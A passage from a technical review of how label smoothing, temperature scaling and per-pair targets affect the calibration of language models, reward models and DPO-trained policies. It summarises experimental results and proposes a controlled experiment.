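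In trained networks, smoothing may act more like temperature scaling than the table suggests. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) found that training on soft labels shrinks the features that feed a classifier's last layer. If they shrink by a factor of T, the logit for a class changes from w·f + b to w·f/T + b, where f is the feature vector, w the weights and b a constant. This is the same as temperature scaling, except that b is not divided by T. The ceiling of 1 − s also applies only to the optimum on the training data, so a smoothed model can still give a new pair a larger margin.

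### A two-class test with language models

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ran an experiment that closely resembles preference training. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are small by today's standards, to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. With smoothing, the targets were 0.9 and 0.1, the same targets as in smoothed DPO with s = 0.1.

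On new Quora questions, smoothing raised RoBERTa's ECE from 2.3 to 6.1. The straight line in the table predicts nearly the same result. The plain model was right 91.1 per cent of the time, and if its whole calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 93.4 per cent. Smoothing should change that to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.934 = 0.847, which is 6.4 points below the model's accuracy. For BERT, the same calculation gives 5.9, and the measured ECE was 6.3. At least on this task, the theory for many votes describes a real fine-tuned model well.

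Temperature scaling then lowered the plain RoBERTa's ECE to 0.9 but raised the smoothed model's to 8.7. The increase is odd because a temperature fitted to real outcomes should reduce underconfidence. One possible explanation is that Desai and Durrett fitted it to smoothed labels. That would move the model's confidence toward 0.829, which is 8.2 points below its accuracy of 0.911. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether rescaling can fix a smoothed model's calibration.

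Smoothing did better on unfamiliar data. On pairs of Twitter posts, it lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 9.6 to 8.9. After scaling with the temperature from the Quora data, the ECE was 7.9 without smoothing and 5.3 with it. On HellaSwag, a deliberately difficult common-sense test, smoothing cut RoBERTa's ECE from 11.9 to 2.1. The models trained without smoothing were overconfident on most of the new data, so any method that lowered confidence would have helped there. On one of the three shifted datasets, however, smoothing raised RoBERTa's ECE from 3.6 to 4.5.

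### Smoothing in supervised fine-tuning

Before preference training, larger language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn to imitate example answers one token at a time. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that this step makes models overconfident. They fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The table gives the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after training on Tulu 3, one of these datasets.

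| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, smoothed | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.6 | 2.8 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 1.2 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.1 | 2.0 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ECE for every model, dataset and test in their main comparison, and accuracy moved by at most 1.1 points. (The HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after training on the Alpaca dataset are identical in every digit, which looks like a copying error.) But the comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline. With rescaling, the models trained without smoothing might have been as well calibrated as the smoothed ones, as happened with the image classifiers.

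It is also unclear why a smoothing rate of 0.1 should suit these tests. The smoothing applies to the next token and spreads 0.1 of the target probability over the whole vocabulary, so each of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens receives about 0.0000004. The tests instead measure how often the model's top choice among a few answers is right. No argument connects the smoothing rate to that accuracy, so the good calibration is an empirical finding that might not hold at another rate or on another task.

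### Vocabulary and hidden size

Label smoothing improved calibration less in small models with large vocabularies. Among Llama 3 models, the improvement was clear with 8 billion parameters but much smaller with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a limit on how confident such models can become.

A language model summarises the text so far in a list of D numbers, where D is the hidden size. The output layer turns this list into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The length of the resulting vector of logits is at most ρ√D, where ρ combines the size of the output weights with the size of the numbers in the list. To be confident, the model must lift one logit far above all the others, and the more tokens compete, the bigger that lead has to be. Under this limit, the highest probability that any token can reach is

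1 / (1 + (V − 1)γ), where γ = exp(−ρ√(DV/(V − 1)))

Huang, Lu and Zeng give a lower bound on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The bound grows roughly as V · exp(−ρ√D), where V is the vocabulary size and D is the hidden size. If the bound is high enough to prevent overconfidence, smoothing has nothing to correct. For example, if ρ is 0.3 and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, a hidden size of 2,048 caps the probability of any one token at 0.75, while a hidden size of 4,096 allows 0.999. With only 32,000 tokens, the smaller model could reach 0.96.

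The bound is valid, but it explains the measurements only if ρ stays small, and training can enlarge the weights that determine ρ. Gemma 2 2B is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It has a hidden size of just 2,304 and a very large vocabulary, yet it was by far the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to Gemma 2's soft cap on its logits, which they say lowers the bound. But a soft cap squeezes large logits together, which should make confident predictions harder. The cause of the pattern across the Llama models seems unsettled.

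### Other languages

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to translated versions of MMLU-style tests in 29 and 42 languages. Gemma 2 2B had an average ECE of 5.1 on the 42-language test before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, its ECE was 31.7 without label smoothing and 4.4 with it. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 2.3, 7.1 and 3.2.

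In Yoruba, which was not in the fine-tuning data, plain fine-tuning raised confidence but not accuracy, and smoothing prevented most of the rise in confidence. As with the Twitter posts, smoothing helped where training had made the model more confident but no better. The gains were less consistent on the harder 29-language test. After fine-tuning on OpenHermes, smoothing cut Gemma's ECE from 17.1 to 8.7, but Llama's only from 15.9 to 15.3. This study has no temperature-scaled baseline either.

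### A direct comparison in fine-tuning

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, did include one. They first found that most of the overconfidence comes from examples the model can already answer. On science questions it could already answer, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. Their method, CogCalib, therefore smooths only the examples on which the model's loss is already low. The table shows the ECE of Llama 3 8B on three tasks. The ensemble averages the predictions of three fine-tuned models.

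| Task | Plain | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Selective smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande, small (two options) | 20.5 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 9.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Selective smoothing easily beat temperature scaling, but temperature scaling did surprisingly badly. It removed less than a fifth of the calibration error on BoolQ, even with 1,000 held-out questions. Guo and colleagues used it to remove almost three quarters of the error on the two-class film-review task, with 872 held-out examples. A single temperature should be able to correct most of a model's general overconfidence, so the baseline may have been weaker than it could have been.

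In another test, temperature scaling made calibration much worse. Wang, Shi and colleagues fitted a temperature on HotpotQA, where the model writes its own answers, and used it on multiple-choice questions. The ECE on OpenBookQA rose from 12.7 to 40.7, while selective smoothing gave 5.4. For written answers, they had defined confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which differs from the probability of a multiple-choice option. A temperature is valid only for the kind of confidence and the kind of data it was fitted on.

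Wang, Shi and colleagues found that smoothing every example lowered accuracy. They attribute this to the examples that the model couldn't yet answer. Huang, Lu and Zeng saw almost no drop in accuracy. The difference may come from the training data, since Wang, Shi and colleagues trained on the narrow tasks that they tested.

### Which findings apply to preference pairs?

Models can be overconfident with only two classes. *Don't Just Blame Over-Parametrization for Over-Confidence* (Bai et al., 2021) proves that this happens even when the model has the right form, for a broad family of link functions that includes the sigmoid. The film-review and BoolQ results show the same overconfidence in practice. The paper also constructs a link function and a loss that make a model underconfident at some probabilities. The case for fitting a temperature to held-out votes should therefore also apply with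 two classes. So should the risk that smoothing hides the difference between easy and hard examples, because that risk depends on memorisation and not on the number of classes.

Label smoothing may harm distillation less in preference models than in image classifiers. Müller and colleagues attribute the harm in classifiers to lost information about how much an image resembles each wrong class. A preference pair has only one losing response, so a student model could learn only the size of the margin from it.

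The vocabulary argument probably doesn't apply to reward models or DPO. A reward model outputs a single number, so it has no vocabulary to spread probability over. In DPO, the margin adds up differences over whole responses, so a model can be nearly certain about a pair even if it is never certain of its next token. For example, if the log-ratios favour the winner by only 0.25 per token over 200 tokens, the total difference is 50. At β = 0.1, that gives a margin of 5 and an implied preference probability of 0.993.

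Disagreement between annotators matters most when applying these results to preference data. Most of the experiments above used tasks with one accepted answer, so confidence near 1 is often justified, but it isn't justified for a pair that annotators really disagree about. Whether smoothing helps with such pairs depends, as before, on whether the model has memorised its labels or averages over similar pairs.

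Temperature scaling can also fail if the held-out labels hide disagreement between annotators. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small example in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of points. They fitted a temperature to the majority's labels and got T = 0.62, which sharpened the predictions. The ECE fell from 3.3 to 1.1 against the majority's labels but rose from 6.3 to 9.6 against individual annotators' labels. For one network on CIFAR-10 images with real human labels, fitting to the majority labels gave T = 2.03, while fitting to the full spread of votes gave T = 3.18.

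The same bias would affect preference pairs. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer one response and each label is the majority of three votes, the label favours that response 89.6 per cent of the time. Fitting a temperature to such labels would push confidence toward 0.896 instead of 0.8.

Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen vote per example worked as well as the full distribution. Individual votes are noisy, but the noise averages out across a dataset, and temperature scaling estimates only one number. Ordinary preference datasets with a single vote per pair are therefore well suited to fitting a temperature T. Removing the disputed pairs from the held-out set would make T too low.

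## What have experiments measured about reward confidence?

Most experiments on preference losses measure either the quality of the trained model's text or accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the response labeled as preferred gets the higher reward. Neither measure shows whether the predicted probabilities are right. Only a few studies measure calibration or log loss, and they do so for different events.

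### Reward models on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark that gives a reward model a prompt and four responses, one of which counts as correct. Its leaderboard records how often the correct response gets the highest reward. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, asked how well the models' confidence matches these results. They turned the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two responses. The probability that response i is the best is

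exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

(The formula in the paper omits the exponentials, which must be a matter of notation, since rewards can be negative.)

Among the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry models, the better-calibrated ones tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact requirements. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer entirely wrong.

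The link between accuracy and calibration error is partly arithmetic. If every model gave 95 per cent confidence to the response it ranked higher, the most accurate model would have the smallest calibration error, even though no model's confidence had been adjusted to match its accuracy.

The ECE here also differs from the one for preference pairs, because it pools the probabilities of all four responses. Suppose a model gives its favourite response a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and its favourite is correct 80 per cent of the time. Its ECE is 17 for the favourites alone but 8.5 for all four responses, because three quarters of the pooled predictions are the 0.01s, which have smaller errors.

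Calibration on RewardBench 2 also measures how well confidence matches the benchmark's labels, rather than human votes. If 70 per cent of people would choose the correct response, a model that assigns it a probability of 0.7 is calibrated to people but looks underconfident on the benchmark. Even with human votes, good calibration for the best of four responses would not guarantee good calibration for pairs; Thies and colleagues prove that neither implies the other.

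Another of their experiments did use pairs, though the items were films and political parties. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, and these were the best calibrated of the methods they tried on pairs. When they converted the same pairwise probabilities into a single score per item, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, the resulting model was poorly calibrated. This fits the argument of Wills and colleagues that differences between rewards cannot represent every pattern of preferences. The experiment did not measure how large the effect is for written responses.

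### Ratings instead of a single reward

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 instead of a single reward. These probabilities come from a language model's next-token predictions, using only the nine digits. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Equal ratings count for neither side. If both distributions are uniform, each response beats the other with probability 0.44 and they tie with probability 0.11.

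A second version of the method also uses labels that mark each response as good, normal or bad. Training pushes good responses towards ratings of 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3. The table gives the results on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 69.6% | 26.7 |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6 |
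| Ordinal reward model with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2 |

The fall in ECE from 26.7 to 5.2 is not evidence against ordinary reward models, because the baseline is apparently Qwen before any preference training. The paper identifies it only by the name of the underlying language model. The ECE also measures how well the model sorts responses into bad, normal and good, and the best model had an advantage because it trained on labels of exactly this kind. On pairs from the same benchmark, it was slightly less accurate than the version without quality labels (88.9 against 91.3 per cent).

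It is unclear whether the best model was less confident than the baseline. If all the expected calibration error (ECE) came from overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 96.3 per cent for the baseline and 96.1 per cent for the best model. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain the best model's lower ECE.

### Targets from rating gaps

A study of margin matching tested reward confidence on human preferences. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, give each pair its own target probability, based on the difference between the two responses' ratings:

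target for the higher-rated response = σ(γ × rating gap)

The number γ sets how much a one-point gap in ratings counts. The loss is otherwise the smoothed loss, with a different smoothing rate for each pair. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4 and run from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues used three values of γ on this dataset, and these values lead to quite different targets.

| Rating gap | Reward models (γ = 0.5) | 7-billion-parameter policy (γ = 1.1) | 2-billion-parameter policy (γ = 2.2) |
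|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

For the policies, γ was tuned by accuracy on validation pairs. People prefer the better response in a one-point pair with a particular frequency, so at most one of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.90 can be right. The method separates clear pairs from doubtful ones, but its overall level of confidence depends on a setting that was not fitted to votes.

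The calibration test compared plain DPO with margin matching, using 7-billion-parameter Gemma models trained on UltraFeedback. The test pairs came from RewardBench's Prior Sets, which draw on older human preference data such as Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. DPO was poorly calibrated, overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Margin matching had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE).

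This supports pair-by-pair targets, but the comparison doesn't isolate calibration. Margin matching was also more accurate on these pairs, at 67.7 per cent compared with 58.3 per cent for DPO, and higher accuracy alone can lower an overconfident model's ECE. The study also didn't rescale DPO's margins with a temperature. A single temperature might have removed much of the difference, though it could not have corrected both overconfidence and underconfidence.

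The margins also changed during training as the theory of memorised labels predicts. Over the first two passes through the data, the average margin on validation pairs rose gradually under both DPO and margin matching. In the third pass, it rose sharply under DPO, while the quality of the model's answers fell. Under margin matching, whose targets require only finite margins, the average margin stayed moderate and the answers improved.

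Some individual pairs from a second dataset, SHP, show the difference. SHP contains answers to Reddit posts, scored based on users' positive and negative votes. For two answers with scores of 142 and 140, DPO gave the higher-scored one a probability of 0.96, while margin matching gave it 0.69. For two answers with scores of 66 and 14, DPO gave the higher-scored one 0.24, while margin matching gave it 0.91.

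Even 0.69 may be too high for the first pair. The targets depend only on the difference between the scores, so 142 against 140 gets the same target as 3 against 1. At γ = 0.3, which Kim and colleagues used for the larger model on this dataset, that target is 0.65. If we could read the scores as votes in a direct contest, the higher-scoring response would have about 50 per cent of the votes at 142 against 140 and 75 per cent at 3 against 1.

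### Margin matching against uniform smoothing

Kim and colleagues also trained models with uniform smoothing but tested only the quality of those models' answers. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 6.84 |
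| Plain DPO | 7.40 |
| Smoothed DPO, s = 0.1 | 7.12 |
| Smoothed DPO, s = 0.2 | 7.12 |
| IPO | 6.50 |
| DPO without equally rated pairs | 6.93 |
| DPO on rating gaps above 1 | 7.03 |
| DPO on rating gaps above 2 | 7.07 |
| Margin matching | 7.53 |

They conclude that setting a separate target for each pair works better than using one smoothing rate for all. Uniform smoothing with s = 0.1 gives every pair a target of 0.9, whereas margin matching gives about 65 per cent of the pairs a target of 0.9 or less and the rest a higher one. If the rating-based targets are correct, uniform smoothing is therefore too confident about many close pairs and too cautious about clear ones.

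The MT-Bench scores are weak evidence that smoothing does harm. Equally rated pairs made up only 6 per cent of the data, and their labels carry almost no information about quality. Yet removing them lowered DPO's score by 0.47, more than the 0.28 it lost through smoothing. Differences of this size may therefore come partly from chance in training. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, and it picks the checkpoints that scored best on MT-Bench itself.

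The comparison also used the dataset on which plain DPO already did well. On SHP, by contrast, DPO scored 6.49, below the 6.84 of the model without preference training, while margin matching scored 7.23. Kim and colleagues suspect that noise in the human votes caused DPO's poor result. Smoothing might have helped more on SHP, but they report no smoothed model for it.

Margin matching also improved ordinary reward models, which suggests that its benefits don't depend on DPO. In one test, a reward model chose the best of n answers from the same language model. The quality of the chosen answer peaked at 64 candidates with standard reward models but kept rising up to 256 with margin matching. This is evidence about ranking, but choosing the highest reward doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

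### Smoothing in generative reward models

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested uniform smoothing on a generative reward model, which reads both responses and predicts the letter A or B to name the better one. The probability of that letter is the preference probability, so the model needs no separate reward. GRAM first learns to write pairs of responses without labels, then learns to choose between them with smoothing s = 0.1.

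The table shows the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter models on RewardBench and on test pairs from the same source as the training data. "Two-label" smoothing moves the weight from the correct letter to the other letter, while standard smoothing apparently spreads it over the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Smoothing | Same source | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, labels only | None | 65.3% | 78.8% |
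| Generative, labels only | Standard | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Generative, labels only | Two-label | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| GRAM | None | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| GRAM | Standard | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| GRAM | Two-label | 70.6% | 83.6% |

Wang and colleagues seem to overstate the importance of smoothing when they call it critical for training their models. Smoothing raised GRAM's accuracy on RewardBench by 1.5 points, while leaving out the first training stage lowered it by 3.9 points. But standard smoothing lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.3 to 79.5 per cent on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

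Accuracy was highest at a smoothing rate of s = 0.01 on test pairs from the same source as the training data, and at s = 0.1 on RewardBench. Above 0.1, it fell on both. A rate chosen for its test accuracy reflects how far the test data differ from the training data, so it cannot also be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

Smoothing also improved the policies trained on the reward model's scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 6.8 per cent with an unsmoothed generative reward model, 8.8 per cent with standard smoothing and 12.6 per cent with GRAM. The reward in this setup is the model's probability that an answer is better than a reference answer. If the model gives 0.99 to every fairly good answer, the policy gets almost no extra reward for improving further. Less extreme probabilities may therefore give a more useful signal, whether or not they are calibrated. This explanation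 is a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not measure calibration.

### Log loss in a music model

In the closest thing to a direct test, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to compare pieces of generated music on musical quality and on how well they followed the instructions (*CMI-RewardBench*). They trained it first on 110,000 pairs labelled by an AI model, then on a few thousand labelled by people, and used smoothing only in the first stage. The paper gives the smoothing rate as 0.2 using the image-classification convention, which means the targets were 0.9 and 0.1 and s was 0.1.

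After the first stage, Ma and colleagues tested the model on human labels. Without smoothing, its accuracy was about 71 per cent, but its log loss could exceed 1.2, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5. A model with this accuracy and the same confidence on every pair would have to be 98 per cent confident to reach a log loss of 1.2. With smoothing, the log loss was 0.56 and the accuracy 72 per cent.

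The log loss of 0.56 also shows that the smoothed model kept some resolution. At 72 per cent accuracy, the best constant confidence is 0.72, which gives a log loss of 0.59. The smoothed model did better, so it must have been more confident on some easy pairs than on hard ones.

This is good evidence that the smoothed model had better probabilities, but smoothing may not be the only reason. The unsmoothed model trained for about 14,000 steps, or six passes over the data, while the smoothed one trained for only one and a half passes. Stopping early also limits overconfidence, as explained in earlier sections.

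In the paper's tests with smaller datasets, longer training made the model's probabilities worse even with smoothing. With 4,000 AI-labelled pairs, the log loss was 0.67 when the model made as many passes over the data as it did over the larger sets. The log loss rose to 0.72 when the model instead trained for the same number of steps as on the larger sets, and so repeated the pairs far more often. This is worse than assigning every pair a probability of 50 per cent. The rankings did not get worse, with accuracy at 58 to 59 per cent in both cases.

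The second stage of training raised accuracy further.

| Training | Musical quality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| AI labels without smoothing, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| AI labels with smoothing, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

The gains from smoothing correspond to 13 and 15 of the 500 test pairs, so much of them could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues also found that smoothing made the choice of checkpoint less important. With smoothing, accuracy after fine-tuning stayed within about one percentage point of 75.3 per cent, whether the first stage lasted 2,000 steps or 20,000.

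### Why the gains differ

When there are many similar pairs to average over, uniform smoothing shrinks every margin but does not change the ranking. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from imperfect training or limited data, which differ between the studies. GRAM trained for a single pass over as many as 400,000 labelled pairs, which limits memorisation, and smoothing raised its accuracy by a point or two.

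The unsmoothed music model trained for several passes on labels from an AI judge that agreed with human labels on musical quality only 60 per cent of the time. This repeated training produced high confidence in preferences that the second stage then had to reverse in only 250 steps. Smoothing may have helped because it produces smaller margins, which are easier to reverse in so few steps.

B-Pref found that smoothing helped only marginally in simulated control tasks. Its simulated teachers make mistakes at random, and smoothing does not identify which labels are wrong.

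The most accurate model may not have the best probabilities. In the music study, log loss more than halved while accuracy hardly changed. Noise correction can improve a ranking but push the margins too high.

### Tests with flipped labels

Researchers have also reversed some training labels on purpose to test how robust each method is to wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues tested noise-corrected DPO this way on generating positive film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data, and found it more robust than plain DPO and heuristics such as smoothing. The results of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, suggest the opposite for errors that follow a pattern.

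*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tries instead to identify which labels are wrong. Like Christiano and colleagues, it includes label noise in the predicted preference, but it gives each pair its own weight w between 0 and 1, equivalent to a flip rate of 1 − w. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 gives the pair no effect on training, and 0 reverses the label.

One vote can't determine both the weight and the margin, so the method adds a penalty for moving w away from 1. It first trains a model with plain DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and the policy. It measures how strongly the model contradicts a label by dividing the margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation. A pair loses weight only if its margin contradicts the label by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. With a cut-off of 1, a pair with a margin of −2 standard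 deviations has a weight of 0.73 after the first update. The penalty weakens as the weight falls, so a pair that the model keeps contradicting can end up with its label reversed.

In tests with 10 to 30 per cent of labels flipped, the win rate of this method did not fall as the flip rate rose. It even beat DPO trained on the original, unflipped labels. One possible reason is that the method also discounted errors already in the original data.

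A better policy may still have worse reward confidence. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 80 labels favour the response that cites a source, and plain DPO first learns the right probability, 0.80. If the method then treats the 20 dissenting labels as errors and reverses them, the labels become unanimous and the best margin is infinite. When those 20 labels come from people who really disagree, the method has removed their opinions from the data and pushed the learned probability towards 1. The paper notes that reducing weights makes the margins grow with each round, which is why it standardises them.

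Its theory doesn't rule this out. In a simplified linear model, it proves that the method recovers the direction of the preferences, meaning which features count for and against a response, and identifies flipped labels whose margins are large enough. It doesn't prove that the margins have the right size, which calibration requires. The proof also assumes that, on most pairs, nearly everyone prefers the same response.

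PLC-DPO, which sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, also relies on standardised margins. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes the method as estimating how likely each state is for a pair and mixing the corresponding losses, rather than choosing one state. Even an apparently clean pair therefore keeps some weight on the reversed label, which amounts to smoothing at a rate that depends on the pair. But the rate comes from a fixed formula applied to the model's own margins, so a confident mistake by the model can look like a flipped label, and telling the two apart requires new human votes.

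### The missing experiment

None of these studies uses ECE, the Brier score or log loss on held-out pairs to compare models that differ only in whether their preference loss was uniformly smoothed. Kim and colleagues left their smoothed models out of their calibration measurements. Wang and colleagues evaluated smoothed models without measuring calibration. Ma and colleagues measured log loss, but they changed the length of training along with the smoothing.

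A fairly simple experiment would be to train the same language model on the same single-vote pairs with plain DPO, smoothed DPO at several rates and noise-corrected DPO. Researchers would keep β fixed, repeat each run with different random seeds, and test checkpoints from the first pass through the data to well after the model has memorised it. In theory, smoothing at 0.1 should make the model underconfident early in training, with a probability of about 0.74 for an 80 per cent majority. Later, plain DPO should become overconfident on new pairs, and smoothing may then look better.

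Each checkpoint also needs a test after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on a separate set of votes. If smoothing's advantage disappears, smoothing only changed the scale of the margins, which a developer can do more easily after training. If the smoothed model has a higher log loss than the plain one after scaling, it has probably lost resolution. The linear readout for smoothed losses, given earlier, would help check this.

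Single votes are enough to compare log losses. Repeated votes on each pair would also show how far each model is from the true preference shares. Suppose a model gives response A a probability of q, and a share v of k people vote for A. The squared difference (q − v)² is too large on average, because v varies by luck. Subtracting the expected effect of luck gives an unbiased estimate of the model's squared error on that pair:

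(q − v)² − v(1 − v)/(k − 1)

The result for a single pair can be negative, but the average over many pairs is meaningful. For detecting a model that predicts 0.74 when the true share is 0.80, ten votes on each of 2,000 pairs would give an estimate about two and a half times as precise as two votes on each of 10,000 pairs, although both use 20,000 votes.

Repeated votes also show how accurate a model could be. In the music study, new annotators agreed with the original test labels about 75 per cent of the time, but a perfect model could score higher, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair had an 85 per cent majority, annotators would agree about 75 per cent of the time, and a perfect model would match 85 per cent of individual votes. If half the pairs were unanimous and the other half evenly split, the agreement rate would be about the same, but a perfect model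 would match only 75 per cent of votes. Researchers need several votes per pair to tell which case better describes the data.

The test pairs should include responses written by the newly trained models as well as older ones, since preference training changes what a model writes.

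## Does a calibrated reward make the policy's own probabilities calibrated?

If a loss in the experiment just described gave margins that matched people's votes perfectly, reward confidence would be calibrated. But the language model would still favour the majority's choice far more strongly than people do, because of how DPO defines the margin.

### From the margin to the policy's odds

The margin m is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Dividing by β and moving the reference model's probabilities to the other side gives

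log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + m/β

This holds by definition for a DPO model at every point in training. For a policy trained with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model, it holds at the optimum, where m is the difference between the two rewards.

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, the reference model is equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1. The calibrated margin is 1.386, so the policy's log-odds of writing A rather than B are 1.386/0.1 = 13.86. A therefore gets 0.999999 of the two responses' combined probability. These are odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, compared with people's odds of 4 to 1.

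Smoothing barely changes this. With s = 0.1 and many votes, the preference estimate falls to 0.74 and the margin to 1.05, but A's share is still 0.99997. The table shows A's share under a perfectly calibrated margin for other values of β and other reference models.

| A's share under the reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
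| 0.50 | 0.999999 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Of these settings, only β = 1 with equal reference odds gives 0.80. If the reference odds are 99 to 1 in favour of B, a policy with β = 1 gives A a share of 4 per cent, even though four in five people prefer A.

A trainer could instead choose the smoothing rate to calibrate the policy's probabilities. With equal reference odds and β = 0.1, the policy gives A a share of 0.8 if the margin is 0.139, which requires s = 0.44. The same rate gives roughly the right shares for other majorities, 0.61 for 60 per cent and 0.89 for 95 per cent. But the implied preference probability for the 80 per cent pair would then be 0.53, so at β = 0.1 the same margin can't be right for both reward confidence and the policy's odds.

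### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this gap as a bias of the training objective, because it remains even if the reward model is exactly right. They show that replacing KL in the penalty with other common measures of distance from the reference model doesn't remove the gap. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy gives the minority's choice almost no probability. With no penalty, a 51 per cent majority is enough to cause this.

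Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, one response had nearly all of the reference model's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They are unsure of the cause but suspect differences in length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token response is about a million times as likely as a 40-token one. At β = 0.1, an 80 per cent preference for the longer response would only just offset that difference.

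Length also makes the measured collapse hard to interpret. A policy can strongly favour one text over another and still express the second text's opinion often, because the same opinion can be worded in many ways. A more direct test would be to sample many responses to a prompt and count how often each opinion appears.

### A penalty that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues then look for a different penalty, one that leads to a policy with

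π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all responses)

For any two responses, such a policy's odds equal people's odds under the Bradley-Terry model. They call this preference matching.

To derive the penalty, suppose the policy maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the optimum r + R(π) + πR′(π) has the same value for every response. If the policy matches the reward, r is log π plus a constant. Then R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −log π plus a constant, so R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the objective is the average reward plus the entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy. This is equivalent to the usual KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that is uniform over all possible responses.

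Nearly all possible responses are gibberish. OPT-1.3B generates each token from a vocabulary of 50,272, and after training with the new objective it no longer produced natural text. Its perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability of a token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is at least α, and keep the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They tried α values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Whole responses almost never have probabilities this high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens, although the theory concerns whole responses.

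The remaining mismatch is the KL divergence between the probabilities that the policy and the reward model give to the two responses in a pair. For Llama-2-7B with β = 1, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The improved policy was still far from matching the reward model. A policy that is certain of one response has a divergence of 1.57 if the reward model gives that response a 21 per cent chance. The policy's responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average. Longer responses have a larger −log π, so the bonus may have encouraged length as well as variety.

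### When is matching desirable?

Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. They give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If the chain uses a language model to predict what customers want, it matters whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80 between the two.

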